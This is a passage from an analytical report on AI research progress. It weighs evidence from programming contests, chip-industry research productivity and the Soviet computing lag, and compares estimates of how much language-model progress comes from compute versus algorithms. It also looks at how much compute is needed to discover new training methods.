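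That last gain, of 2.2 points, is uncertain, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests it could easily be zero. There is better evidence that extra rivals do less harm on unpredictable problems than on routine ones. The small gain isn't surprising, because nearly all rooms had between 15 and 20 people. With independent draws from a normal distribution, going from 15 to 20 raises the expected best by only 0.13 standard deviations. The study provides little evidence about going from 15 people to 1,500.

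It is also unclear how far the discouragement carries over to AI. Researchers in one laboratory mostly earn salaries and don't lose their pay when a colleague has the better idea. Competing companies are more like TopCoder contestants, and a crowded market could lead some of them to invest less. Theorists disagree about how the strongest competitors respond to more rivals. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* shows that highly skilled people may work harder as rivals enter, because they expect the runner-up to be better. In the TopCoder data, however, high scores fell most, by 9.4 points per added rival at the 90th percentile compared with 1.7 at the median. Boudreau and colleagues don't draw strong conclusions from this, because scores can't go below zero and low ones had little room to fall.

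Searching was very cheap in these contests. TopCoder paid a little over $1 million in prizes for them over about ten years. Only about a third of the contests offered cash, and the results were much the same without it. Every competitor had a computer good enough to test a solution. These conditions are close to ideal for the view that more people means more progress, but extra people improved the best result, if at all, only when the right approach was uncertain.

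### Keeping up Moore's law

The TopCoder contests lasted just over an hour, whereas the chip industry has been adding researchers for decades. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. As Kortum's model predicts, research effort had to keep growing, by about 7% a year, just to keep transistor density growing at a constant percentage rate.

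The 18 is based on an "effective" number of researchers, which Bloom and colleagues calculate by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so it also counts money spent on laboratories and equipment. It shows that the whole research effort became less productive in percentage terms, but not how much of that effort had to come from people.

Whether the decline is bad news depends on the baseline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, objects that constant exponential growth is odd to expect. By its count, chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, to some 32 million times its original level. It would hardly be surprising if the next doubling took more people than the first.

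In Jones's formula, density $A$ is proportional to $L^{\lambda/\beta}$ in the long run, which makes it possible to combine these two numbers. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings, so

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \approx \frac{25}{4.2} \approx 6$$

Each doubling of research effort went with about six doublings of density, a factor of 64. By that standard, adding researchers was unusually productive in the chip industry. However, the data give only this ratio, so they can't separate how much researchers duplicated one another's work ($\lambda$) from how quickly improvements became harder to find ($\beta$). The calculation also credits the whole gain in density to research effort, even though the industry's tools improved throughout the period.

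This history also complicates the argument of Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, which treats the falling cost of computation as something AI researchers can count on. The cost fell because a different and rapidly growing group of researchers kept finding ways to lower it.

Taken literally, the formula implies that an isolated country with twice its rival's research effort would eventually have chips 64 times as dense, a lead of about a decade. The Soviet Union had nearly twice as many scientists and engineers as the United States, but it was about a decade behind in chips.

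### The Soviet Union

The Soviet research workforce was very large, but it may not have been larger than the American one. According to Schneider (1994), in *Research and Development Management*, the Soviet Union had 10% more scientists and engineers in research and development than the United States in 1965. By 1987 it had more than 1.65 million, nearly twice the American figure. But the Soviet count included anyone with an advanced degree in science or engineering and anyone who taught in higher education. Schneider suggests that a fairer comparison is with all Americans in science and engineering jobs, of whom there were more than 4.6 million in 1988. These totals cover every field, not just computing.

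Estimates of the Soviet lag in computing differ. Wellman's *A Chip in the Curtain* (1989) cites 1985 estimates of 10 to 15 years. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* reports that Western experts generally put the lag in information technology at five to ten years or more. By the end of 1987 Americans were using more than 38 million computers, while Soviet planners were aiming to produce tens of thousands a year.

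One explanation is that the government abandoned the country's own designs in favor of copying IBM's, which meant that Soviet engineers had to wait for each IBM product and would always be some years behind. In the mid-1960s Soviet institutes were developing several families of computers, including the BESM, Ural, Minsk and Vesna. In 1967 the government approved a single compatible series, the Ryad, and by the end of 1969 it had chosen to copy IBM's System/360. Time magazine described the resulting machines as close copies of a series that IBM had introduced in 1964, and thought that Soviet computers lagged most in speed. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* found that Soviet designers had also patterned machines on IBM's next series, the 370.

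According to Cappiello's University of Maryland thesis, foreign computers were already far superior when the Soviet government made its decision in 1967. The Soviet Union had fallen behind while it still had several competing designs, so the decision can't have caused the original gap, although it may have made the gap permanent.

V. K. Levin, who led the preliminary project, defends the choice to copy IBM's design in Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. Levin argues that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write original system software, and that an exact copy of the IBM design would run IBM's software. Documentation for the IBM machines was also much easier to get than for the British and German alternatives, whose makers later fell further behind IBM. Levin has an obvious interest in defending the choice,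 but the argument about software is good. Each of the earlier designers had wanted to keep developing their own machine. A country with six incompatible computers and little software for any of them gets much less from parallel search than one whose teams can use each other's work.

A different explanation is that Soviet researchers lacked equipment. Wellman describes a 1984 review in which eight computer scientists analysed 900 translated Soviet papers. They found much of the work pedestrian, with few new ideas, but saw research expanding in areas where poor hardware had previously prevented it. Soviet scientists partly made up for weak machines with better mathematics, and their military and space programmes got respectable results that way. But once chips held more than about 64,000 components, engineers needed computers to design them, so a country with poor computers had trouble making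 better ones. An American export embargo also kept IBM out of the Soviet market. Of the five cases, the Soviet one is the closest parallel to AI, where compute is both a product of research and a tool for it.

The last explanation is that few people had much reason to develop or use computers. According to Schneider, pay in science fell from 138% of the average industrial wage in 1940 to 97% by the late 1980s. Research institutes had little contact with industry, and strict controls on travel and communication made it harder for ideas to spread. Factory managers had good reasons to avoid computers. Wellman explains that they met production quotas by hoarding supplies, understating their capacity and altering reports, which accurate computer records would have exposed. After about 20 years of official effort, only 7.5% of centrally controlled enterprises had installed the automated management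 systems that planners wanted.

I find incentives the most convincing deeper cause. They were in place before 1967 and help explain why the country had so few good computers, which the equipment explanation does not account for. But Wellman was an American military officer writing during the Cold War, and all of these problems occurred together in one country, so we can't separate the effect of incentives from that of hardware. The case shows that a very large research workforce is not enough, but not what the same workforce would have achieved with good equipment and a reason to use it.

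### Conditions that recur in the successes

The bomb project, the less predictable TopCoder problems and the chip industry shared some conditions despite enormous differences in scale. In the first two, nobody knew beforehand which approach would work, so it was worth trying more than one. In all three, people had the means to test their ideas properly, whether an enrichment plant, a home computer or a research budget that grew for decades. They also had a measure of success that was hard to fake. A test explosion shows whether a bomb works, a test suite scores a program automatically, and anyone with a microscope can count transistors. Soviet planners, by contrast, relied on figures that factory managers routinely altered.

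The bomb project's leaders could also see every route at once, move people from a failing design to a better one, and feed one plant's product into another. Lenfle considers this overall control indispensable for combining approaches. TopCoder's contestants worked without it, but their problems were small enough for one person to finish in an hour.

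## How much of AI's progress do scaling studies credit to compute, and how much to better algorithms?

The historical cases don't separate the effects of people and equipment. Language models offer better data, because analysts have performance records and training compute estimates for hundreds of them. Several groups have used these to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. Epoch AI's newest figures imply that compute accounts for about 41% of the growth. Other reasonable estimates range from under 30% to nearly 80%, and much of the gain seems to have required both compute and better methods.

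### Error, size and data

Most of these studies start from a scaling law. The standard one for language models is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss $L$ measures how badly it predicts. $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. $E$ is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra error from having a finite model and finite data. Researchers estimate the constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from many training runs. None of these letters has the meaning it had in earlier formulas. Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly $6ND$.

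Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. With these values, the predicted loss for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training data is 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54, or 2.58. Making both the model and the data ten times as large takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the predicted loss to 2.13. The avoidable part of the loss falls by half, from 0.89 to 0.44, and halving it again would take roughly another hundred times the compute. Returns to compute diminish steeply but predictably, which helps explain why companies have been willing to pay for ever larger training runs.

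Two years earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published influential scaling laws and concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, ten times the compute calls for 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann's team found that parameters and data should each grow by about 3.2 times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers traced Kaplan's result to small models, uncounted parameters and a poorly chosen training setting.

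The correction was itself algorithmic progress, since it let developers get a better model from the same compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that it cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time.

### Dividing up the growth

If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows twelvefold. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so compute's share of the growth is

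$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 4 + \ln 3} = \frac{1.39}{2.48} \approx 56\%$$

The newest rates give compute a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows fiftyfold a year and that compute's share is 41%.

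The growth rate of training compute is much more certain than that of efficiency. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, and across that interval compute's share would range only from 38% to 44%. Its range for efficiency growth is twofold to fiftyfold a year. Compute's share would be 70% at the low end of that range and 29% at the high end.

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth in training compute comes from bigger budgets and a quarter from better chips. According to *Trends in AI*, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives growth in training compute of a little over fivefold a year.

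### Estimating efficiency from past models

Nobody can count efficiency the way they count chips, so researchers infer it from results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the estimate that became the standard reference. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that developers had tested on the same few collections of text, and they added the date to the scaling law. In their version, a model from year $Y$ performs as if it had more parameters and data than it really does:

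$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y_0$ is a base year, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which methods improve. The preferred fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, this adds up to about a 22,000-fold gain, while training compute grew roughly a millionfold. Compute's share is then about 58%.

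They also divided up the fall in prediction error, rather than the growth in effective compute, using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have arrived. By this measure, scaling (larger models and more data) accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on which models one compares. For example, it accounts for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and 95% from an early transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) to GPT-2.

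Compute and methods improved together throughout the period, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge this, and that no pair of models in their data directly shows a gain close to 22,000-fold. Their fit also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could badly bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the earlier study. With updated data, the 95% interval for the study's central estimate of threefold a year runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

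Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of prediction error. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and then looked at families of models, such as Meta's Llama 2, whose members share a training recipe but differ in compute. Within a family, extra compute is the main reason that one model beats another. On average, a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points to the score. Frontier models gained 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute would explain, so the annual gain in efficiency is

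$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used. Llama 2 alone gives efficiency gains of fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The less compute seems to help within a family, the more of the historical improvement this method attributes to efficiency, so a small error in measuring the effect of compute greatly distorts the efficiency estimate.

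### Gains that grow with scale

These estimates all assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. They began with ablations, in which they removed one component of a small transformer, or swapped it for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

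Most of the components Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as newer ways of normalising signals inside the network, cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because the savings overlapped, all the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual savings. Even after adding other studies' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain a factor of only about 76 at small scale, which leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained.

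They then trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted a simpler scaling law, in which the avoidable error falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute. For a modern transformer the exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093. For a transformer with several older components it was 0.089, so the newer components save roughly the same proportion at any size. But the LSTM's exponent was only 0.067, which means that it falls further behind as compute grows. To match the transformer at a fairly high loss, it needed 7.9 times the compute. At a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. From these exponents, the transformer's advantage grows as

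$$C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}$$

where $C$ is now the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase nearly doubles the advantage.

Hoffmann's correction to Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data also matters more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a saving of about 1.2-fold for a run of $10^{20}$ operations and 3.7-fold for one of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, the budget they use for 2023. At that budget, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers saves a factor of 352 and all the remaining changes save a factor of 2.6, so the three savings multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Hoffmann's correction account for 88% of that total. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed only about a fifth of algorithmic progress to the transformer.

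Much of the efficiency gain exists only at large scale, which undermines the neat split between compute and algorithms. At $10^{16}$ operations, a typical budget for about 2013 on the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, the same innovations cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. If developers had first scaled up their old methods to the 2023 budget and then switched to the new ones, compute would have contributed a factor of 1.3 million and the switch a factor of 3,360, so compute's share would be 63%. If they had switched first and scaled up afterwards, the new methods would get credit for a factor of 20 and compute for the rest, which is more than 85%. The total gain is the same in either order, and neither order is the correct one for assigning credit. It seems better to describe the transformer and the extra compute as complements.

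The choice of baseline can even make progress appear where there is none. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Gundlach and colleagues assume that this halves the compute a transformer needs. If a company trained a larger model of this kind every year without changing its methods, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but would not grow when measured against ordinary transformers.

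Well-funded labs also gain more from these methods than small ones, even if everyone can read about them. The transformer was worth far more to those who could afford large training runs, whereas in the theory of parallel search, a published idea is equally useful to everyone.

The estimate for 2023 is uncertain because it extrapolates over several orders of magnitude from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters. If the gap between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with performance at $10^{16}$ operations held fixed, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers, and similar work might improve the LSTM's exponent. The finding that two changes account for most of the progress is more reliable, because it held in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

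The historical data do not rule out scale-dependence either. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested versions of their model in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted almost as well as the version they chose. The true scale-dependence could be stronger, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts models reduced the compute needed by far more than a factor of two, with larger savings as compute grew.

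### Better data and later training

Architecture is only part of what these studies call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two designs have a lot in common, and Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the difference in efficiency.

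Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this at small scale. They picked one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ operations. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, while switching recipes reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. Changing both reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year. This is well below 44, the product of the two separate factors, which is another sign that savings overlap.

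Data may matter less at the frontier. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully selected text because they can't absorb much, while large models can learn from bigger, messier collections. Their tests were also fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, and they didn't study synthetic (AI-generated) data, which companies now use widely.

Better data is hard to credit to either researchers or compute alone. Researchers design the filters and need compute to test them, but companies also buy data. One supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Data can also come from other models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. An analyst who leaves that out will credit better methods with gains that partly came from the larger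 model's compute.

This is a particular concern for estimates based on the model that reached each level of performance with the least training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, takes this approach and gives the highest estimate here. It measures how quickly followers can catch up, which may differ from how quickly the leaders' methods improve.

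Training after the initial text-prediction stage is harder still to account for. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, Epoch AI's index of frontier capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without this training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute. But reasoning models also use much more inference compute, which effective compute leaves out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* covers later training, since its estimate of 3.5-fold a year comes from the length of tasks AI systems can complete, but it estimates the effect of compute from only two model families.

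Using the same fivefold growth in training compute for every estimate shows how much the choice matters.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 59% |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 47% |
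| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 41% |
| MIRI | 60× | 28% |

The two lowest estimates come from experiments on small models, which probably miss some gains that appear only at scale. The highest come from comparing the test scores of released models. Those scores reflect more kinds of improvement, but developers can train models to do well on particular tests. The true figure is probably in between, which would mean compute accounts for very roughly half of the growth.

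### No term for people

Even a precise split between compute and algorithms wouldn't measure how much researchers matter. A scaling law describes what happens when developers add parameters and data while keeping their methods fixed, and it has no term for researchers. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues allow methods to improve, but only as a function of time, so their formula would predict the same progress with ten researchers as with ten thousand. For this reason, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, prefer a production function that includes researchers.

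Better methods can matter a lot even when compute gets a large share of the credit. At Epoch AI's rates, effective compute grows 125,000-fold in three years, compared with 125-fold if methods didn't improve at all.

The growth from better methods can't all be credited to researchers, because they need compute for experiments to improve those methods. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers and experiment compute contribute equally to better methods. At Epoch AI's rates, compute for training and experiments together would then account for about 71% of the growth in effective compute, and researchers for 29%. If researchers contributed four-fifths, compute would account for 53% and researchers for 47%. We can't tell from scaling studies which split is closer to the truth, or how much compute it takes to discover a new method.

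Scaling studies also err in the other direction, by crediting compute with some gains that came from research. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the transformer's main calculations, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Other techniques spread a training run across many chips or stop it from failing partway through. Such techniques add little to measured efficiency, but without them companies couldn't have used nearly so much compute. Patel and Han think that letting companies use more compute was the main contribution of research on model design, more important than the compute it saved. If so, researchers are also responsible for part of the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

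## Do new algorithms need large amounts of compute to discover?

Scaling studies estimate how much algorithmic improvements help, but not how much compute it takes to discover them. If a few chips are enough, a country with many researchers but little hardware could still advance the frontier. The evidence suggests that people have often invented important methods with very little compute. However, recent methods have needed much more, and testing whether a method works in a frontier model requires far larger experiments.

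### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the first systematic attempt to measure how much compute it takes to discover new algorithms. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that went into pretraining two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Because the list was drawn from these models, it leaves out ideas that were widely cited but never used in a strong model.

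For each innovation, Barnett went back to the original paper and added up the arithmetic operations used to train every model in it, including ablations. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations on one machine with eight chips. That is about 28 H100-hours, assuming an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed. The experiments behind a method that DeepSeek published in 2024 for compressing a model's attention memory used $1.56 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or about 108,000 H100-hours. That would take a year and a half on eight H100s, or a little over two days on a cluster of 2,000.

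Nine of the innovations took almost no arithmetic to develop. Most of these are ways of dividing a calculation among many chips without changing the answer, so their inventors didn't have to train whole models to check them. They did still need the chips, and one team used hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s.

For the other 27, the compute used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Chips' performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so a research group would have had to nearly double its budget annually to keep up. The training compute of frontier models grew faster, at about fivefold a year. Experiments like these therefore take a shrinking share of a laboratory's compute if that compute keeps pace with the frontier, and a growing share if the laboratory has a fixed number of chips.

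Barnett also calculated that limiting the compute for each innovation to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting the hardware to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

I think this conclusion is too strong, because the older innovations pull the average down. In Barnett's table, a cap of $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly GPT-2's level, would have allowed 21 of the 36 innovations but none of the eight from 2024. Barnett acknowledges this upward trend. If it continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about $10^{24}$ operations and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Caps at that level might slow progress.

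The estimates also cover only the experiments in each original paper, so they leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed companies keep secret. But they may overstate how much compute was needed, because the researchers would probably have used it more carefully if they'd had less. For frontier models, the missing large-scale tests seem the more serious problem, because a company has good reason to want them before it risks an expensive training run on a new method.

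### Why a small experiment can give the wrong answer

A method's advantage may shrink as models grow. Many papers had reported that alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers at four model sizes, tuning each carefully. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a different family of optimizers beat AdamW in some tests on small models but lost this advantage in larger ones.

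The ranking can also reverse as models get larger. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited set of training text. Repeating it 36 times worked better than 24 times in a model with 35 million parameters, but worse in one with 80 million. A likely reason is that larger models memorise repeated text more easily.

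Some problems barely appear until a model is large. In an ordinary transformer, a copy of the signal bypasses each layer unchanged, which helps keep training stable. A newer design called hyper-connections splits this signal into several streams and lets the model learn how to mix them. It gave better results, but *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) reports that it made training unstable in a model with 27 billion parameters. The error rose suddenly after about 12,000 steps, and the repeated mixing amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000. Depth could cause this. If each layer amplified the signal by 10%, ten layers would amplify it 2.6-fold, which might cause no trouble, but 84 layers would amplify it 3,000-fold.

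Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek fixed the problem by forcing each mixture to be close to a weighted average, which cut the maximum amplification to about 1.6. They tested the fix in models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. DeepSeek then used it in a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, where other instabilities appeared. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two remedies that worked, though the company doesn't fully understand why. Researchers without access to a run of that size would probably not have found them.

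*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the misleading results to poor tuning. Before training a model, developers choose settings such as how large each adjustment to the parameters should be. In a model with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% in a model with 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few combinations on small models could easily reject a good method because its settings were bad. With 16 combinations at each model size, Lourie and colleagues couldn't fit a reliable scaling law, but with 256 they got an accurate one.

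This helps people with little hardware. The smallest of these models trains in under an hour on one chip, so 256 runs take less than 11 days. Lourie and colleagues used small models to study where a transformer should normalise its internal signals, a question that had taken the field years to settle, and reached the answer that works better at scale. But their largest model had only 268 million parameters, and they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate. Small experiments are therefore probably useful but imperfect. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, likewise found that changing the training data generally has similar effects on small and large models.

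### Testing ideas at a ladder of sizes

Laboratories deal with this uncertainty by testing an idea on models of several sizes. If its advantage over the existing method holds up as the models grow, they can be more confident that it will work in the full training run.

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes how the developers of Ling, a family of Chinese models, test a new feature. They train five models with between 500 million and 8 billion parameters, with and without the feature, and plot the difference in error against compute. They used the results to design a model with a trillion parameters. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), researchers tested each technique for DeepSeek-V3 extensively on small models, did a little tuning on large ones and then combined everything in one full run. The tests of low-precision arithmetic included a model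 with about 230 billion parameters, far larger than most university groups could train.

A ladder saves a lot of compute. Training a model with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the data takes about 1% of the compute of a full run, so testing 1,000 ideas at that size would use as much as ten full runs. Suppose the laboratory instead tests all 1,000 at a hundredth of full size, the best 100 at a thirtieth and the best ten at a tenth. Each stage then takes about a tenth of the compute of a full run, and all three together take roughly a third. This works only if the small tests are accurate enough for the best ideas to survive the early rounds.

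### What DeepSeek's methods cost

DeepSeek, for example, found important methods with limited hardware. One of the best known is multi-head latent attention, the attention-compression method in Barnett's table. When a transformer writes text, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. An ordinary transformer stores a separate key and value for each of many "attention heads" in every layer, so a long document can fill a chip's memory.

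DeepSeek's method stores a single compressed list for all the heads in a layer:

$$c_t = W_D h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K c_t, \qquad v_t = W_V c_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the layer's input for token $t$. The matrix $W_D$ compresses it into a much shorter list, $c_t$, and the other two matrices expand that into keys $k_t$ and values $v_t$ for all the heads. The model learns all three matrices during training, so it learns to keep the information it needs. For each token, the model stores only $c_t$ and a small extra key that records the token's position.

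In DeepSeek-V3, this comes to 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes. Llama 3.1 405B, which saves memory by letting groups of heads share keys and values, needs 516 kilobytes. A 100,000-token document therefore takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 52. DeepSeek-V4 also compresses the lists across neighbouring tokens, and it needs a tenth as much memory as its predecessor, V3.2, for a million-token document. These savings mostly apply to running a model rather than training it, although they also help with training in which the model generates a lot of text.

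DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 whose connections between chips were slowed to comply with regulations. Zhao and colleagues write that the network could have supported 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. DeepSeek redesigned the model to send less data over its slowest connections. Scarcity influenced what its researchers worked on, but this doesn't show that they achieved more than they would have with more chips.

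The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of training as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This figure covers only the official training run and explicitly excludes earlier research and ablations, so it is not the full cost of developing the model.

The published experiments can't have added much to the compute used for the final run. Barnett's table includes five innovations that DeepSeek developed itself, and their experiments used about $5.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations in total, about a sixth of the roughly $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ used in the final run. Failed and unpublished experiments are harder to estimate. Renting the same 2,048 chips for a year would cost about $36 million, more than six times the price of the final run. If final runs took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI in 2024, about 10%, the total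 would be about $56 million. DeepSeek had also already tried out its attention method in V2, a complete earlier model with 236 billion parameters.

DeepSeek therefore shows that a skilled company with a few thousand chips can discover valuable methods, but not that a group with eight chips could do the same. These methods have not put DeepSeek ahead, either. It estimated that V4 trailed the leading models by about three to six months in reasoning.

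### What researchers said in 2022

*The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023) reports on CSET's survey, which found talent a more common limit than compute, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed results from the same survey. CSET ran it in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The pool was about 31,000 people in the United States who had published in leading AI journals and conferences or held technical AI jobs in industry. CSET received 410 complete responses, two-thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial ones.

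For their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. This comparison doesn't mean much, since few people would call their own skills unimportant. Asked the more informative question of what they would do first if their budget doubled, 52% said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and only about a fifth said they would buy compute. In the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, although 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

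Respondents gave a rather different answer when CSET asked what drives progress in the field as a whole.

| Factor | Strongly agreed it drove the past decade | Strongly agreed it will drive the next |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

These answers are compatible. Most researchers choose projects that suit their hardware, so they rarely have to abandon one for lack of chips. The field's largest advances may still come from a few projects that need enormous amounts of compute. Gelles and colleagues write that compute constrains progress on large general-purpose models, but that this affects only a small minority of researchers.

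### What universities still contribute

Academics and industry researchers in the survey reported using similar numbers of chip-hours, though the academics may have had slower chips. There is no such parity at the frontier. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone as the $1.5 billion the US government allocated to non-defence academic AI research.

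Public computing programmes narrow this gap but do not close it. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to shared computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Access is also uneven. From 2014 to 2023, the universities with the most research activity used about three-quarters of the computing time on national resources.

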